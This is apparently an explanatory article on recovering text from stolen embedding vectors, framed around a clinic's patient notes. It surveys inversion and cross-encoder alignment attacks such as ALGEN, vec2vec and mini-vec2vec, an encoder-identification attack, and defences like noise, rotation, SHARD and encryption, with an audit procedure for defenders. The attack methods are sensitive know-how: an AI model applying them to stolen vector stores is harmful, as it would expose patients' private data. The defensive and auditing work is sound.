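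Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular text is in a collection. Someone who has stolen a vector store can do this easily by embedding the suspected text and looking for a stored vector with a cosine similarity of 1. An exact match requires the same text, prefix and chunk boundaries, but a near match can also be revealing.

Determining whether a text was in the encoder's training data is harder. Song and Raghunathan found moderate leakage for inputs that were rare in that data. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) describes a newer test, which uses only text to check for personally identifiable information (PII). Given a description of a person, it searches several times for a matching vector in another medium, such as images. If the results are closer to the description and more consistent than those for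 random gibberish, the test classifies the person as having been in the training data. It applies to models trained on text together with another medium, so it doesn't measure how much an ordinary text encoder leaks.

### Running the test on a real collection

The clinic can test its own vectors before anyone steals them. If the encoder can run locally, the auditor should work on a machine without an internet connection, because successful reconstructions are patient data. If the encoder is a rented service, every guessed text goes to the provider, so the clinic's agreement with that provider has to cover the test.

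1. **Define the theft.** Record the encoder, the prefix, the vector length and any compression, and test the vectors in the form in which the database stores them. If the clinic adds noise as a defence, the simulated attacker should know about it.
2. **Draw the sample.** Take several hundred passages at random, covering each type of document and the usual range of lengths. Add some invented records with unusual names and numbers that a language model could not guess.
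3. **Check the attack.** Run it first on public text with a known result. Someone using the released GTR-base model on 32-token Wikipedia passages, with 50 rounds and the wider search, should get over 90 per cent. A much lower score points to a mistake in the set-up.
4. **Fit the attack to the data.** Train the inversion model on public texts of about the same length and type as the clinic's, and keep the test passages out of the training data. If time is short, the results of Seputis and colleagues favour more rounds over a wider search.
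5. **Add controls.** Run the same attack with each record's vector replaced by another record's, and score the output against the original text. This measures how much the program gets right by writing plausible clinic notes.
6. **Score the facts separately.** Count names, diagnoses, dates and doses as well as exact matches and token F1.

Elaasar and Lopes write that their own study lacked some controls, including the swapped vectors and returning the nearest known text. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) used a related control when looking for leaked training data. It compared the attacking model's predictions with and without the embedding, to separate information in the vector from what the model had already learned.

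Here are invented results for 400 notes:

| Recovered correctly | With the note's own vector | With another note's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 3% | 0% |
| Patient's surname | 31% | 1% |
| Diagnosis | 58% | 35% |
| Dose | 12% | 10% |

The surnames are the most serious finding, even though only 3 per cent of the notes were recovered whole. Diagnoses also leak, but by 23 percentage points rather than 58, because diabetes is common at this clinic and the program often guesses it. The difference for doses is small enough to be due to chance.

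Token F1 measures word overlap, so it can miss factual errors and paraphrased leaks. If the original is "Metformin 500 mg caused nausea" and the reconstruction says 850 mg, four of the five words match and the score is 80, despite the wrong dose. The reconstruction "Diabetes tablets made her sick" scores 0, although it reveals nearly all the same information.

A low average recovery rate can still expose many texts if the store is large. If an attack recovers 8 per cent of texts exactly, a thief with a million vectors gets 80,000 texts, and can identify them because their embeddings have a cosine of almost 1 with the stolen vectors. Even if the attack recovers none of 300 test passages exactly, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, or 10,000 texts in a million. That upper limit applies only to the attack that the auditor ran, so the clinic should repeat the test when a stronger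 program appears or when it changes its encoder or chunk size.

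## Reading vectors when the encoder is unknown or little data has leaked

Vec2Text works only if the thief can send guesses to the encoder that produced the stolen vectors. That may not be possible if the clinic trained its own encoder, or if the stolen files don't show which one it used. Different encoders place the same text at unrelated positions, but texts that are close together in one encoder's space are often close together in another's. A thief can use this similarity to translate vectors from one space into the other.

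### Same shape, different position

Which texts belong close together depends mostly on what they mean, not on the encoder. If two encoders agreed on the cosine of every pair of texts, one set of unit vectors would be a rotated copy of the other, possibly mirrored. Here are three texts in two such spaces:

| Text | Clinic's encoder | Thief's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Metformin may cause nausea" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
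| "Appointments for diabetes patients" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| "Clinic opening hours" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Within each space, the cosine is 0.8 between nausea and appointments, 0.6 between appointments and opening hours, and 0 between nausea and opening hours. Comparing vectors across the two spaces is meaningless. The clinic's vector for appointments has a cosine of 0.96 with the thief's vector for nausea, but only 0.6 with the thief's vector for appointments.

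If the thief knows the texts behind these three stolen vectors, they can calculate the rotation. Let the rows of a matrix V be the clinic's vectors and the rows of A the thief's own vectors for the same texts. The thief wants a matrix W for which VW is as close as possible to A. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared distances between the rows, and the solution is

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹ VᵀA

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. With the numbers above, and a semicolon between rows:

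- VᵀV = [1.64, 0.48; 0.48, 1.36]
- VᵀA = [0.6, 1.6; −0.8, 1.2]
- W = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]

This W turns every vector by about 53 degrees. Suppose the thief also has a stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) whose text they don't know. Multiplying it by W gives (−0.28, 0.96), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the thief's vector for appointments, 0.8 with opening hours and 0.6 with nausea. The text is probably about appointments. The thief could also give the translated vector to an inversion program trained on their own encoder. (A secret rotation of the stored vectors is weak protection for the same reason, since known pairs let a thief calculate it.)

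### ALGEN: a few known pairs

The attack in *ALGEN* applies this formula to real encoders. The attacker first trains a language model to reconstruct texts from their own encoder's vectors, using 150,000 public texts. This takes about three hours on one graphics card and requires nothing from the victim. They then fit W to a small number of leaked texts and vectors, use it to translate the other stolen vectors into their own encoder's space, and use the language model to turn the results into text.

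The table gives the ROUGE-L scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100, for 200 texts from a web collection.

| Vectors given to the language model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 7 |
| Stolen vectors, translated with 1 known pair | about 10 |
| Stolen vectors, translated with 30 known pairs | over 20 |
| Stolen vectors, translated with 1,000 known pairs | 38 to 46, depending on the encoder |
| The attacker's own vectors, with no translation | 54 |

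With a single pair, the attack scores only three points above random numbers, so the paper's abstract is generous in calling it "partially successful". One pair determines what W does in only one direction, and a typical encoder has at least several hundred. The result with 1,000 pairs is more serious, with a score of 41 for each of two OpenAI encoders. A better language model would probably recover more, since even the attacker's own vectors reach only 54.

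The reconstructions are approximate. For vectors from an OpenAI encoder, the F1 score comparing named entities in the original and recovered texts was 34 for organisations and 14 for dates, so someone looking for a patient's date of birth would usually fail.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) had already avoided querying the victim's encoder by training a substitute to imitate it, but according to *ALGEN*, that method needs 8,000 pairs of texts and their vectors. An attacker who can't query the encoder to make pairs could submit documents through the clinic's ordinary upload form, then find their vectors in the stolen database if identifiers or dates make them recognisable.

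### vec2vec: no known pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a method that needs no pairs and no queries to the unknown encoder. It takes two sets of vectors computed from different texts, one from the unknown encoder and one from a known encoder. It assumes only that both sets represent text in the same language.

Each encoder has an input adapter, a small network that converts its vectors to a shared space, and an output adapter that converts them back. A common network sits between the adapters. To translate a stolen vector, the program uses the unknown encoder's input adapter, the common network and the known encoder's output adapter. Training imposes four requirements:

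- A vector that goes into the shared space and back out to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return to its start. If F₁ and F₂ are the two translations, training minimises ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.
- Translated vectors should look like genuine vectors of the other encoder. This is the adversarial part. A separate network learns to distinguish the two kinds, while the translator learns to make that impossible. The program does the same for vectors in the shared space.

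The round trip alone isn't enough to identify the right translation. In the rotation example, turning every vector by 10 degrees and then back also returns it to its start and preserves all dot products. The adversarial requirement rules out this rotation because texts don't fill the space evenly. If the clinic has hundreds of texts about diabetes and few about parking, only some rotations place the crowded regions of one space on the crowded regions of the other.

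Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The main test used five encoders, three of them built on BERT. They measured success by translating a vector and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text.

| Encoders and texts | Cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector is nearest | The same without translation |
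|---|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT, Wikipedia | 0.78–0.92 | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Different base models, Wikipedia | 0.74–0.87 | 82–100% | 0% |
| Both built on BERT, medical records | 0.75–0.91 | 46–100% | 59–100% |
| Different base models, medical records | 0.66–0.85 | 1–60% | 0% |

(The paper's introduction mentions a cosine of 0.96, but its table of results stops at 0.92.)

The second row shows vec2vec's main achievement. When the encoders had different base models, their untranslated vectors were useless for matching, but vec2vec found nearly all the matches without any paired examples. Encoders built on BERT were already so compatible that they needed no translation, and for some pairs of these encoders vec2vec made the matching of medical records worse.

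The cosines are much less informative than the matches. In translation from GTR to E5, vec2vec and a rival method that averages candidate vectors both got a cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec matched 84 per cent of the texts and the rival matched none. Vectors that are crowded together have high cosines even when their texts are unrelated, which also explains why the cosines for medical records stayed high when the match rate fell sharply.

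### What the translated vectors revealed

A thief has no list of correct vectors to match against, so Jha and colleagues also tested what a thief could learn about the texts. For 8,192 medical records, they compared each translated vector with the vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two encoders had different base models, the ten nearest descriptions included at least one correct disease for 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 3 to 20 per cent without translation and 76 to 100 per cent with the right encoder. Translation therefore reveals some diagnoses, but far fewer than access to the encoder does. For tweets, translated vectors revealed the topic about as often as the right encoder did, but even the right encoder gave the correct topic at most about a third of the time.

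The team then ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that 80 per cent of the reconstructions leaked some information. One email about criticism of Enron in a television programme was reconstructed as a garbled sentence about a complaint to the public, with the company's name misspelt but recognisable. The team used the same lenient question for GPT-4o as in the original ZSinvert study and reported no control with swapped vectors.

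The medical test also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The translators had learned from a million Wikipedia vectors produced by the supposedly unknown encoder. Someone who stole only the clinic's database wouldn't have those vectors and would have to train on the vectors of the clinical notes instead.

Training is also unreliable. Between related encoders, 14 of 15 attempts reached a matching rate of 80 per cent within a fixed training time, but only 3 of 15 did between unrelated ones. A thief without known pairs can't measure the matching rate, so would have to judge each attempt by its training losses or by whether the recovered texts make sense.

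### mini-vec2vec: ten minutes on an ordinary processor

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main Wikipedia test with a much simpler method. It drops the adapters and adversarial training and instead fits a single matrix close to a rotation.

The program first subtracts the average vector from each pile and scales the results to length 1. It then sorts each pile into 20 clusters and compares the clusters' centroids. Suppose the three positions in the rotation example are centroids, and the thief doesn't know their subjects. In each space, one centroid has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the others, one has 0.8 and 0, and one has 0.6 and 0. Only one way of matching them makes all the cosines agree. For real centroids the agreement is approximate, so the program looks for the matching π that maximises

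Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ · S′π(i)π(j)

where S and S′ contain the cosines between centroids in the two spaces. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, because any single attempt may go wrong.

The matched centroids serve as landmarks. The program describes each vector by its cosines with these landmarks, then pairs it with the average of the 50 vectors in the other pile that have the most similar descriptions. It fits a rotation to these rough pairs, uses it to translate the vectors, finds better pairs among their new neighbours, and fits the rotation again, usually for 50 to 100 rounds.

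With about 26,000 vectors per encoder, this method matched 96 to 100 per cent of texts in all 20 combinations of source and target encoder. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Accuracy from E5 to GTR, the hardest case for vec2vec, rose from 82 to 96 per cent, so the earlier errors came mostly from the training method, not from a real difference in shape. The final cosines were only 0.49 to 0.71, partly because subtracting the average removes a large component that all the vectors share.

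Dar tested only one collection, drew both sets from it, and did not try to recover any text. The replication confirms that the embedding spaces align on Wikipedia material, but it doesn't address the poor results on medical records.

### Querying the encoder during the attack

An attacker who can query the encoder doesn't need leaked pairs or a large collection of vectors. ZSinvert uses the encoder to score its partial texts. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) think such searches take too many queries to be practical, so in *Zero2Text* they combine this approach with translation.

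As Raelijohn and colleagues describe the method, a language model proposes sentences, and the program learns a matrix from the attacker's own encoder to the victim's while the attack is running. Each sentence sent to the victim's encoder supplies another known pair. The program can then use the matrix to estimate where further candidates would lie in the victim's space, and select the promising ones. It fits the matrix by ridge regression, which adds a small penalty to least squares:

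W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X holds the attacker's vectors, Y the victim's vectors for the same sentences, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Without the penalty, the inverse would not exist while there are fewer pairs than dimensions. As the guesses improve, the pairs also get closer to the subject of the stolen text, so the attacker doesn't need training data from the same field.

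### Identifying the encoder from search results

Sometimes the attacker can find out which encoder the system uses. The number of dimensions in the vectors narrows the choice, and a configuration file may name the encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an attacker can also identify it from ordinary search results, without seeing any vectors or scores.

The Embedding Inference Attack requires a copy of the searchable documents and a list of possible encoders. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query on the copy with each candidate encoder, and eliminates the encoders that return a different set of documents. In a test with 13 public encoders and about 7,400 passages, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions could each identify the right encoder when the system returned three passages, and 4,547 could when it returned five. All 11 strings of random letters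 also worked, probably because training doesn't lead different encoders to place gibberish in similar positions.

A reranker did not prevent the attack. Refusing to return passages with a cosine similarity below 0.5 stopped the random strings, but 580 of the generated questions still worked. This threshold also cut one encoder's recall from 54 to 15 per cent. Hiding the retrieved passages from users is another option, but then they can't check the sources of an answer.

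The attack is easiest against a service that searches public documents, where the secrets are in users' queries. It wouldn't work directly on the clinic's private notes, but it might work if the same system also searched published leaflets. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test whether the attack still works when the attacker splits the documents differently from how the system splits them.

The table compares what each method requires.

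| Method | Known text–vector pairs | Queries to the unknown encoder | Vectors needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable inversion | About 8,000 | None | The pairs and one target | Approximate text |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 | None, if the pairs have leaked | The pairs and one target | Approximate text |
| ZSinvert | None | Many for each text | One target | Approximate text |
| Zero2Text | None in advance | Yes, for each text | One target | Approximate text |
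| vec2vec | None | None | 50,000 or more for good matching | Vectors in a known space |
| mini-vec2vec | None | None | About 26,000 in the test | Vectors in a known space |
| Embedding Inference Attack | None | Searches through the system | None | The name of the encoder |

Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but its formula can't work without the matching texts.

### How universal the geometry is

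Jha and colleagues present their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In the original version, Huh and colleagues (2024) conjectured that large neural networks converge on the same representation of the world. Jha and colleagues add that if the networks share a data type and training objective, a program can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples.

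The evidence supports this best for general English text and encoders of similar size. Elsewhere it is patchier:

- **Model families.** Translation between GTE and a Qwen3 encoder with four billion parameters matched 88 to 92 per cent of texts, though among only 1,024 candidates. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the rate ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.
- **Number of vectors.** When vec2vec had a million vectors from the known encoder but only 10,000 from the unknown one, it matched 1 per cent of texts. With 50,000 it matched 81 per cent.
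- **Subject matter.** ALGEN's score for OpenAI's ada-002 fell from 24 to 19 when the language model had learned from a different collection of English texts.
- **Language.** An English attack on the same encoder scored 24 on English texts, 12 on French and 5 on German. The output was often an English paraphrase, but translating it back added little more than a point at most. A model trained on French scored 23 on French, so much of the loss comes from the model that writes the text.

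Close neighbours are another problem for the hypothesis. In a 2024 comparison by Caspari and colleagues, cited by Raelijohn and colleagues, encoders whose spaces were similar overall still returned largely different documents in their top ten. The Embedding Inference Attack relies on these differences. They don't contradict the near-perfect matching in vec2vec, because finding a text among thousands of mostly unrelated ones is easier than putting the ten most relevant documents in the right order. For example, two encoders can both place a note about metformin near 50 others on the drug but differ in which of the 50 is closest to it.

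A linear translation can work well even between spaces with different shapes, because a general matrix can stretch and squash as well as rotate. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) makes this distinction for embeddings learned from brain scans of people looking at photographs. Rotations found without paired examples could translate one person's embeddings into another's. This is stronger evidence of a common shape, though only for images.

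*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. It concerns networks that learn from pairs of views of the same thing. It proves that separately trained networks of one such type learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each pair consists of two observations of the same scene. If each pair is instead two damaged copies of one observation, the result depends on the type of data. The proof doesn't cover the text encoders in these attacks, but it suggests that the choice of training pairs matters. Many text encoders learn from the same public datasets, which may make them more alike than the hypothesis alone would predict.

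The clinic can measure its own risk without settling the hypothesis. An auditor can treat the clinic's stored vectors as stolen, embed public medical texts with a different encoder, and run mini-vec2vec on the two sets of vectors. The auditor has the original notes, so they can compute the correct vectors and count how many of the translated ones match. A low count would not rule out a successful ALGEN attack, so the auditor should also fit W to 30, 300 and 1,000 known pairs and check how many names and diagnoses each version recovers.

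## Protecting vectors that must stay searchable

Search and inversion both rely on similar texts having nearby vectors. The clinic could scramble its vectors until "Metformin may cause nausea" was no closer to a question about metformin than the opening hours are. This would stop a thief from learning anything from the vectors, but it would also stop patients from finding answers.

The clinic has some room to defend its vectors because patients and thieves use them differently. Search needs only the rough order of the scores, while recovering exact wording takes precise positions, so the clinic can make its vectors slightly less precise. Patients also search through the clinic's own software, which can hold a secret key that the thief lacks. The defences in this section are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

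### Random noise

The simplest way to blur a vector is to add a random number to each coordinate:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λz

Here z is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base vectors of texts cut to 32 tokens, with ten rounds of correction by Vec2Text. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when two texts share more short word sequences. The cosines in the table are calculated for vectors of length 1.

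| Noise λ | Cosine with the original vector | Search (nDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, search loses 2 per cent of its score and reconstruction loses 87 per cent. (The paper's running text describes search as preserved at 0.1, but its table shows search collapsing there.)

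Noise at this level changes a document's score by only about 0.01, because most of it is perpendicular to the query. The scores of the nausea leaflet and the appointments page differ by 0.096, so their order would almost always stay the same. At λ = 0.1, scores change by about 0.1, and among a million documents, the largest chance gain for an irrelevant one is nearly 0.5. The corrector in Vec2Text has a harder task than search because it depends on smaller differences. In the Nabo Gass example, a guess with the wrong birth date and birthplace already had a cosine of 0.99 with the stolen vector, while noise at λ = 0.01 reduces a vector's cosine with its original to 0.96.

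Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the collections and found the same pattern, with a noise strength of 0.01 again working best. They warn that the strength needs careful tuning. In the table, a tenth as much noise gives little protection, and ten times as much ruins the search.

Both tests used a Vec2Text model trained on clean vectors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy ones might help the attack. The noisy vectors still contain enough information to tell very similar texts apart. Suppose a thief has two candidate texts, the right one and another whose vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the right one's. On average, the right text scores 0.01 higher against the noisy vector. The noise changes that difference by only about 0.0014, so the right text scores higher nearly every time. If the clinic's notes follow a fixed pattern, a thief can still try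 every combination of name and disease.

Adding new noise each time a text is embedded also gives weak protection if the thief gets several copies. If the clinic re-embeds its collection every night, the thief can average thirty nightly backups and reduce noise of 0.01 to about 0.002. The clinic should therefore draw the noise once for each text and reuse it.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy sets a limit on how much anyone can learn from a noisy output. For a single text, a method M satisfies it if, for any two texts x and y and any set S of possible outputs,

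P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, leaving δ aside, any given noisy vector can be at most 2.7 times as likely to come from the nausea leaflet as from the opening hours. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times.

This guarantee holds against every attacker, including future ones, but it conflicts with search. If a vector could almost equally well have come from the leaflet or the opening hours, the search can't tell the two apart either.

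Chakraborttii and colleagues tried eleven values of ε on 500 Wikipedia vectors. Even at ε = 100, the search found only 55.8 per cent of the true ten nearest neighbours, and at ε = 10 it found 0.4 per cent. ROUGE-L (the measure of word overlap from the deletion study) stayed between 0.073 and 0.083. Fluent guesses score 0.073, so the noise had removed nearly everything the reconstruction program could use, although the researchers say these scores show that it never fully stopped reconstruction.

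Their values of ε are unreliable, though. The textbook formula they used to set the noise is proven only for ε below 1. They also took 1 as the largest distance between two vectors, although opposite unit vectors are 2 apart. At the weaker noise levels, the cosines they list don't match the noise they describe.

In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) calibrated the noise with a method that is also valid for large ε. No setting he tested combined useful search with meaningful protection. At ε = 1, nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, was at most 0.011. Search was as good as with his own method in only three settings, all at ε = 32,768, where the privacy guarantee allows a probability ratio with more than 14,000 digits. In those settings, someone with a list of clean vectors could match at least 99.5 per cent of the noisy ones to their originals at the first attempt.

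### Shorter and coarser numbers

Rounding also blurs a vector, and many databases already do it to save space. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to 8 bits and ran Vec2Text on the result:

| Collection | Search before (nDCG@10) | Search after | Reconstruction before (BLEU) | Reconstruction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
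| NFCorpus | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| SciFact | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

8-bit rounding gave less protection in Chakraborttii and colleagues' compression test, where it lowered ROUGE-L by only 7 per cent on the same encoder, so it may not always be the strong defence with almost no drawback that it looks like here. Their texts were longer and hard to reconstruct even without rounding, which may explain part of the difference.

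The large drops in the table are also surprising because the rounding errors should be small. In a vector of length 1 whose largest coordinate is 0.15, rounding to 8 bits changes each number by at most 0.0006. Noise at λ = 0.001 is stronger, yet it lowered BLEU by only 10 per cent. Unusually large coordinates would make the rounding coarser, but something else in the set-up may also have contributed.

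Rounding is also easier to counter than noise because it isn't random. A thief can round the vectors of their own guesses in the same way, and a correct guess will then match the stored vector exactly. As Seputis and colleagues point out, they can also train an inversion model on rounded vectors. Neither study tested these attacks.

Shortening vectors has similar limits. Kurilenko kept only half of the directions, those in which a collection's vectors vary most. This lowered nDCG by between about 0 and 5.3 points (on a scale of 100), depending on the encoder and the collection. The discarded part is permanently lost, but the rest still describes the text well enough to find it.

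### A secret rotation

A rotation leaves every distance intact. The clinic picks a secret matrix R that turns all vectors by the same amount, stores Rx instead of x, and turns each query the same way before searching. For a rotation, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

(Rx) · (Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x · y

The following rotation sends (a, b, c) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b, c):

| Text | Original vector | Stored vector | Cosine with the query, before and after |
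|---|---|---|---|
| "Side effects of metformin" (query) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| "Metformin may cause nausea" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Appointments for diabetes patients" | (0.48, 0.8, 0.36) | (−0.352, 0.864, 0.36) | 0.864 |
| "Clinic opening hours" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The cosines between the documents also stay the same. For example, the leaflet and the appointments page still have a cosine of 0.928. Search quality is therefore unchanged, but a thief who runs an ordinary inversion program on the stored vectors gets nonsense.

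Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to 500 deleted 768-dimensional vectors. ROUGE-L fell from 0.207 to 0.073, the score fluent guessing gets. After they undid the rotation, it rose to 0.215. Undoing a rotation restores the original vectors almost exactly, so the extra 0.008 probably comes from differences between runs. The protection depends entirely on keeping the rotation R secret. The search software needs R for every query, so a thief who takes the whole server may also get R.

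A thief without the key can calculate it from known texts and their stored vectors, as in the alignment attacks. Kurilenko did this to a system that halves the number of dimensions in each vector and then rotates the result. He needed about as many known pairs of text and vector as the shortened vectors had dimensions. He then matched 99.8 per cent of the vectors to the right paragraph, using a reference collection that contained the same paragraphs.

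Even a thief with no known pairs could try mini-vec2vec, which finds a rotation using only the pattern of distances between vectors. A rotated copy of a public encoder's space should be easier to align with the original than a different encoder's space, because rotation preserves those distances exactly.

### Noise chosen by a trained network

Ordinary noise hits useful and sensitive information alike. Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, trained a network to choose the noise for each vector. The network picks a random change, removes the part along a learned direction v, and scales the rest to a fixed length ε (here a length, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). Training rewards it for three things:

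- staying close to the original vector f₀;
- making a classifier less likely to detect personal information;
- moving closer to the centroid of a group of vectors.

The first reward has no effect, because the change always has length ε and the distance from f₀ never varies. The paper's formal guarantees concern this length, the direction of the change and the lowest possible reward, so they don't limit what an attacker can recover.

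In tests on four collections, BLEU stayed below 3 and a classifier using the protected vectors was still right at least 70 per cent of the time. But Tang and colleagues tested the protected vectors only on classification, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, and not on search. Their main setting adds a change of length 2.5 to each vector. That is close to the length of random noise with λ = 0.1 in 768 dimensions, about 2.8, which made search collapse in Morris and colleagues' test. The trained noise may damage search less, but without a search test the clinic has no reason to rely on it.

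The attacker in this study ran ordinary Vec2Text and had no access to the trained network. Tang and colleagues did not test an attacker with a copy of the network, who could use it to protect the vectors of millions of public texts and train an inversion model on the results.

### Keeping the query's text from the provider

The clinic may also want to hide its queries from a company that runs both the encoder and the database. *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called STEER. The user embeds the query with a small local encoder, translates the vector into the provider's space, and sends only the translated vector. To learn the translation, the user asks the provider to embed some harmless texts and fits a matrix by least squares. STEER can also use a small neural network instead of a matrix. ALGEN uses the same least-squares formula to attack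 stolen vectors.

The table shows recall on Natural Questions, a collection of search questions and Wikipedia passages. The local encoder was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, and the provider's was GTR-base.

| What the provider receives | Recall, top 5 | Recall, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain query | 62.8% | 90.7% |
| STEER with a neural network | 54.0% | 85.3% |
| STEER with a single matrix | 24.9% | 58.1% |
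| A vector with noise added during encoding | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| A query with names and other details masked | 15.9% | 31.6% |

He and colleagues emphasise the top 100 results, where the network version loses about five points. A clinic that gives a language model only the top five passages would lose almost nine points. They also learned the translation from a fifth of this collection's passages, which is a lot of text to send to the provider first.

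On the translated vectors, Vec2Text's ROUGE-L fell from 77.4 to 22.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100). A query's subject can still leak. One query asked where in the body "fe", the chemical symbol for iron, is best absorbed, and the reconstruction mentioned the absorption of iron. He and colleagues argue that the provider has almost no chance of guessing the user's encoder and translation. But the provider doesn't need to guess them exactly, since the translated vector is meant to land near the provider's own vector for the query. The provider could train an inversion model on vectors translated from several popular encoders, which the team did not test. It also sees which documents each search returns. STEER does not protect stored documents.

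The clinic can also send decoy queries along with the real one. With nine believable decoys, the provider has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which query is real, and the clinic pays for ten searches instead of one. The protection weakens over time, because a patient's five questions about metformin stand out among unrelated decoys.

### A different rotation for each group of documents

A single rotation fails completely once a thief has enough known pairs of original and rotated vectors. Kurilenko's SHARD uses many rotations instead. It first subtracts the collection's average vector from each vector and turns the result so that the most informative directions come first. It then splits each vector into a short prefix, which it leaves readable, and a remainder r. The prefix sorts the documents into groups called cells, and each cell c has its own secret rotation H_c. The server stores H_c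 r instead of r.

To search, the clinic's own software uses the prefix to draw up a shortlist. It then turns the query's remainder with the key of each cell it needs, and the keys cancel:

(H_c r_query) · (H_c r_document) = r_query · r_document

Kurilenko also corrected an error in how an earlier version computed scores. Subtracting the average vector μ from each document vector x changes every score for a query q by the same amount, μ · q, so the ranking stays the same. The earlier version also subtracted μ from the query, which added a term, −x · μ, that differs between documents. This reordered the results and lowered nDCG by up to 0.080. With the corrected score, SHARD ranked documents exactly as the original vectors did in all ten test settings, apart from documents missing from the shortlist.

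SHARD is the only one of the three designs whose inventor tested it against attackers who know how it works and have some known pairs. If 1,000 known pairs are spread over 100 cells, an attacker has about ten for each key. In a test with Vec2Text, hiding the key lowered token F1 from 66.5 to 24.2, but a longer readable prefix and eight known pairs reversed much of that drop. More cells slow the attack down, but there is no number of known pairs below which the documents are safe.

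Changing the keys doesn't stop a thief from recognising records either. The prefix stays the same, and a rotation never changes the length of the remainder, so either can be used to match records across copies. Kurilenko compared two versions of a collection that shared between 25 and 90 per cent of their documents, and each method alone matched at least 99.96 per cent of the shared records. A thief who has identified a letter in one stolen copy can therefore find it in another copy made after the clinic has changed every key. Kurilenko himself says that SHARD offers neither differential privacy nor a cryptographic guarantee for documents.

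### Searching with an encrypted query

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the scheme called CKKS, a server can multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one and add the results together. A dot product needs nothing else. If Enc(x) is the encrypted form of x, the score of the nausea leaflet for the metformin query is

0.6 · Enc(0.8) + 0.8 · Enc(0.6) + 0 · Enc(0) = Enc(0.96)

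The server sends back Enc(0.96), which only the clinic can decrypt. The server can't read the query or the score, but in this version it must have the document's vector in readable form. SHARD combines the two ideas by encrypting the query and storing rotated remainders.

In Kurilenko's tests, encryption changed scores by at most 0.0000023 and never changed which document came first. Packing the query into blocks reduced the data sent to the server by 74 to 87 per cent. It also raised the median search time by 14 to 26 per cent, because the server still returned a separate encrypted score for each candidate. The tests ran on one workstation, so they don't include network delays.

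Encrypting the documents as well would hide far more, but Kurilenko considers that finding the best results among a million documents this way would take too much computation. He and colleagues cite nearly two days for one query over 4,096 items, or about 42 seconds per item. They took this figure from 2023 work and did not measure it themselves, so it is a poor guide to what a system built for vector search could do now.

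Encryption also makes an ordinary index unusable. An HNSW search moves to the linked point closest to the query, but a server that can't read the scores can't identify that point. It must compare the query with every vector or get a shortlist some other way. In SHARD, the readable prefix provides the shortlist. Each query still reveals to the server which cells and documents it involves, and researchers studying encrypted search have previously reconstructed queries and data from such patterns. Hiding these patterns requires private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a record without revealing which one.

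The clinic can ask any vendor of "encrypted vector search" whether the server can rank the vectors without a key. If it can, the server can also measure how close the vectors are to one another, and so can anyone who breaks into it.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. The clinic sends its key only after checking that the right program is running there. The program decrypts the vectors there and can search them with an ordinary index, so search quality doesn't change.

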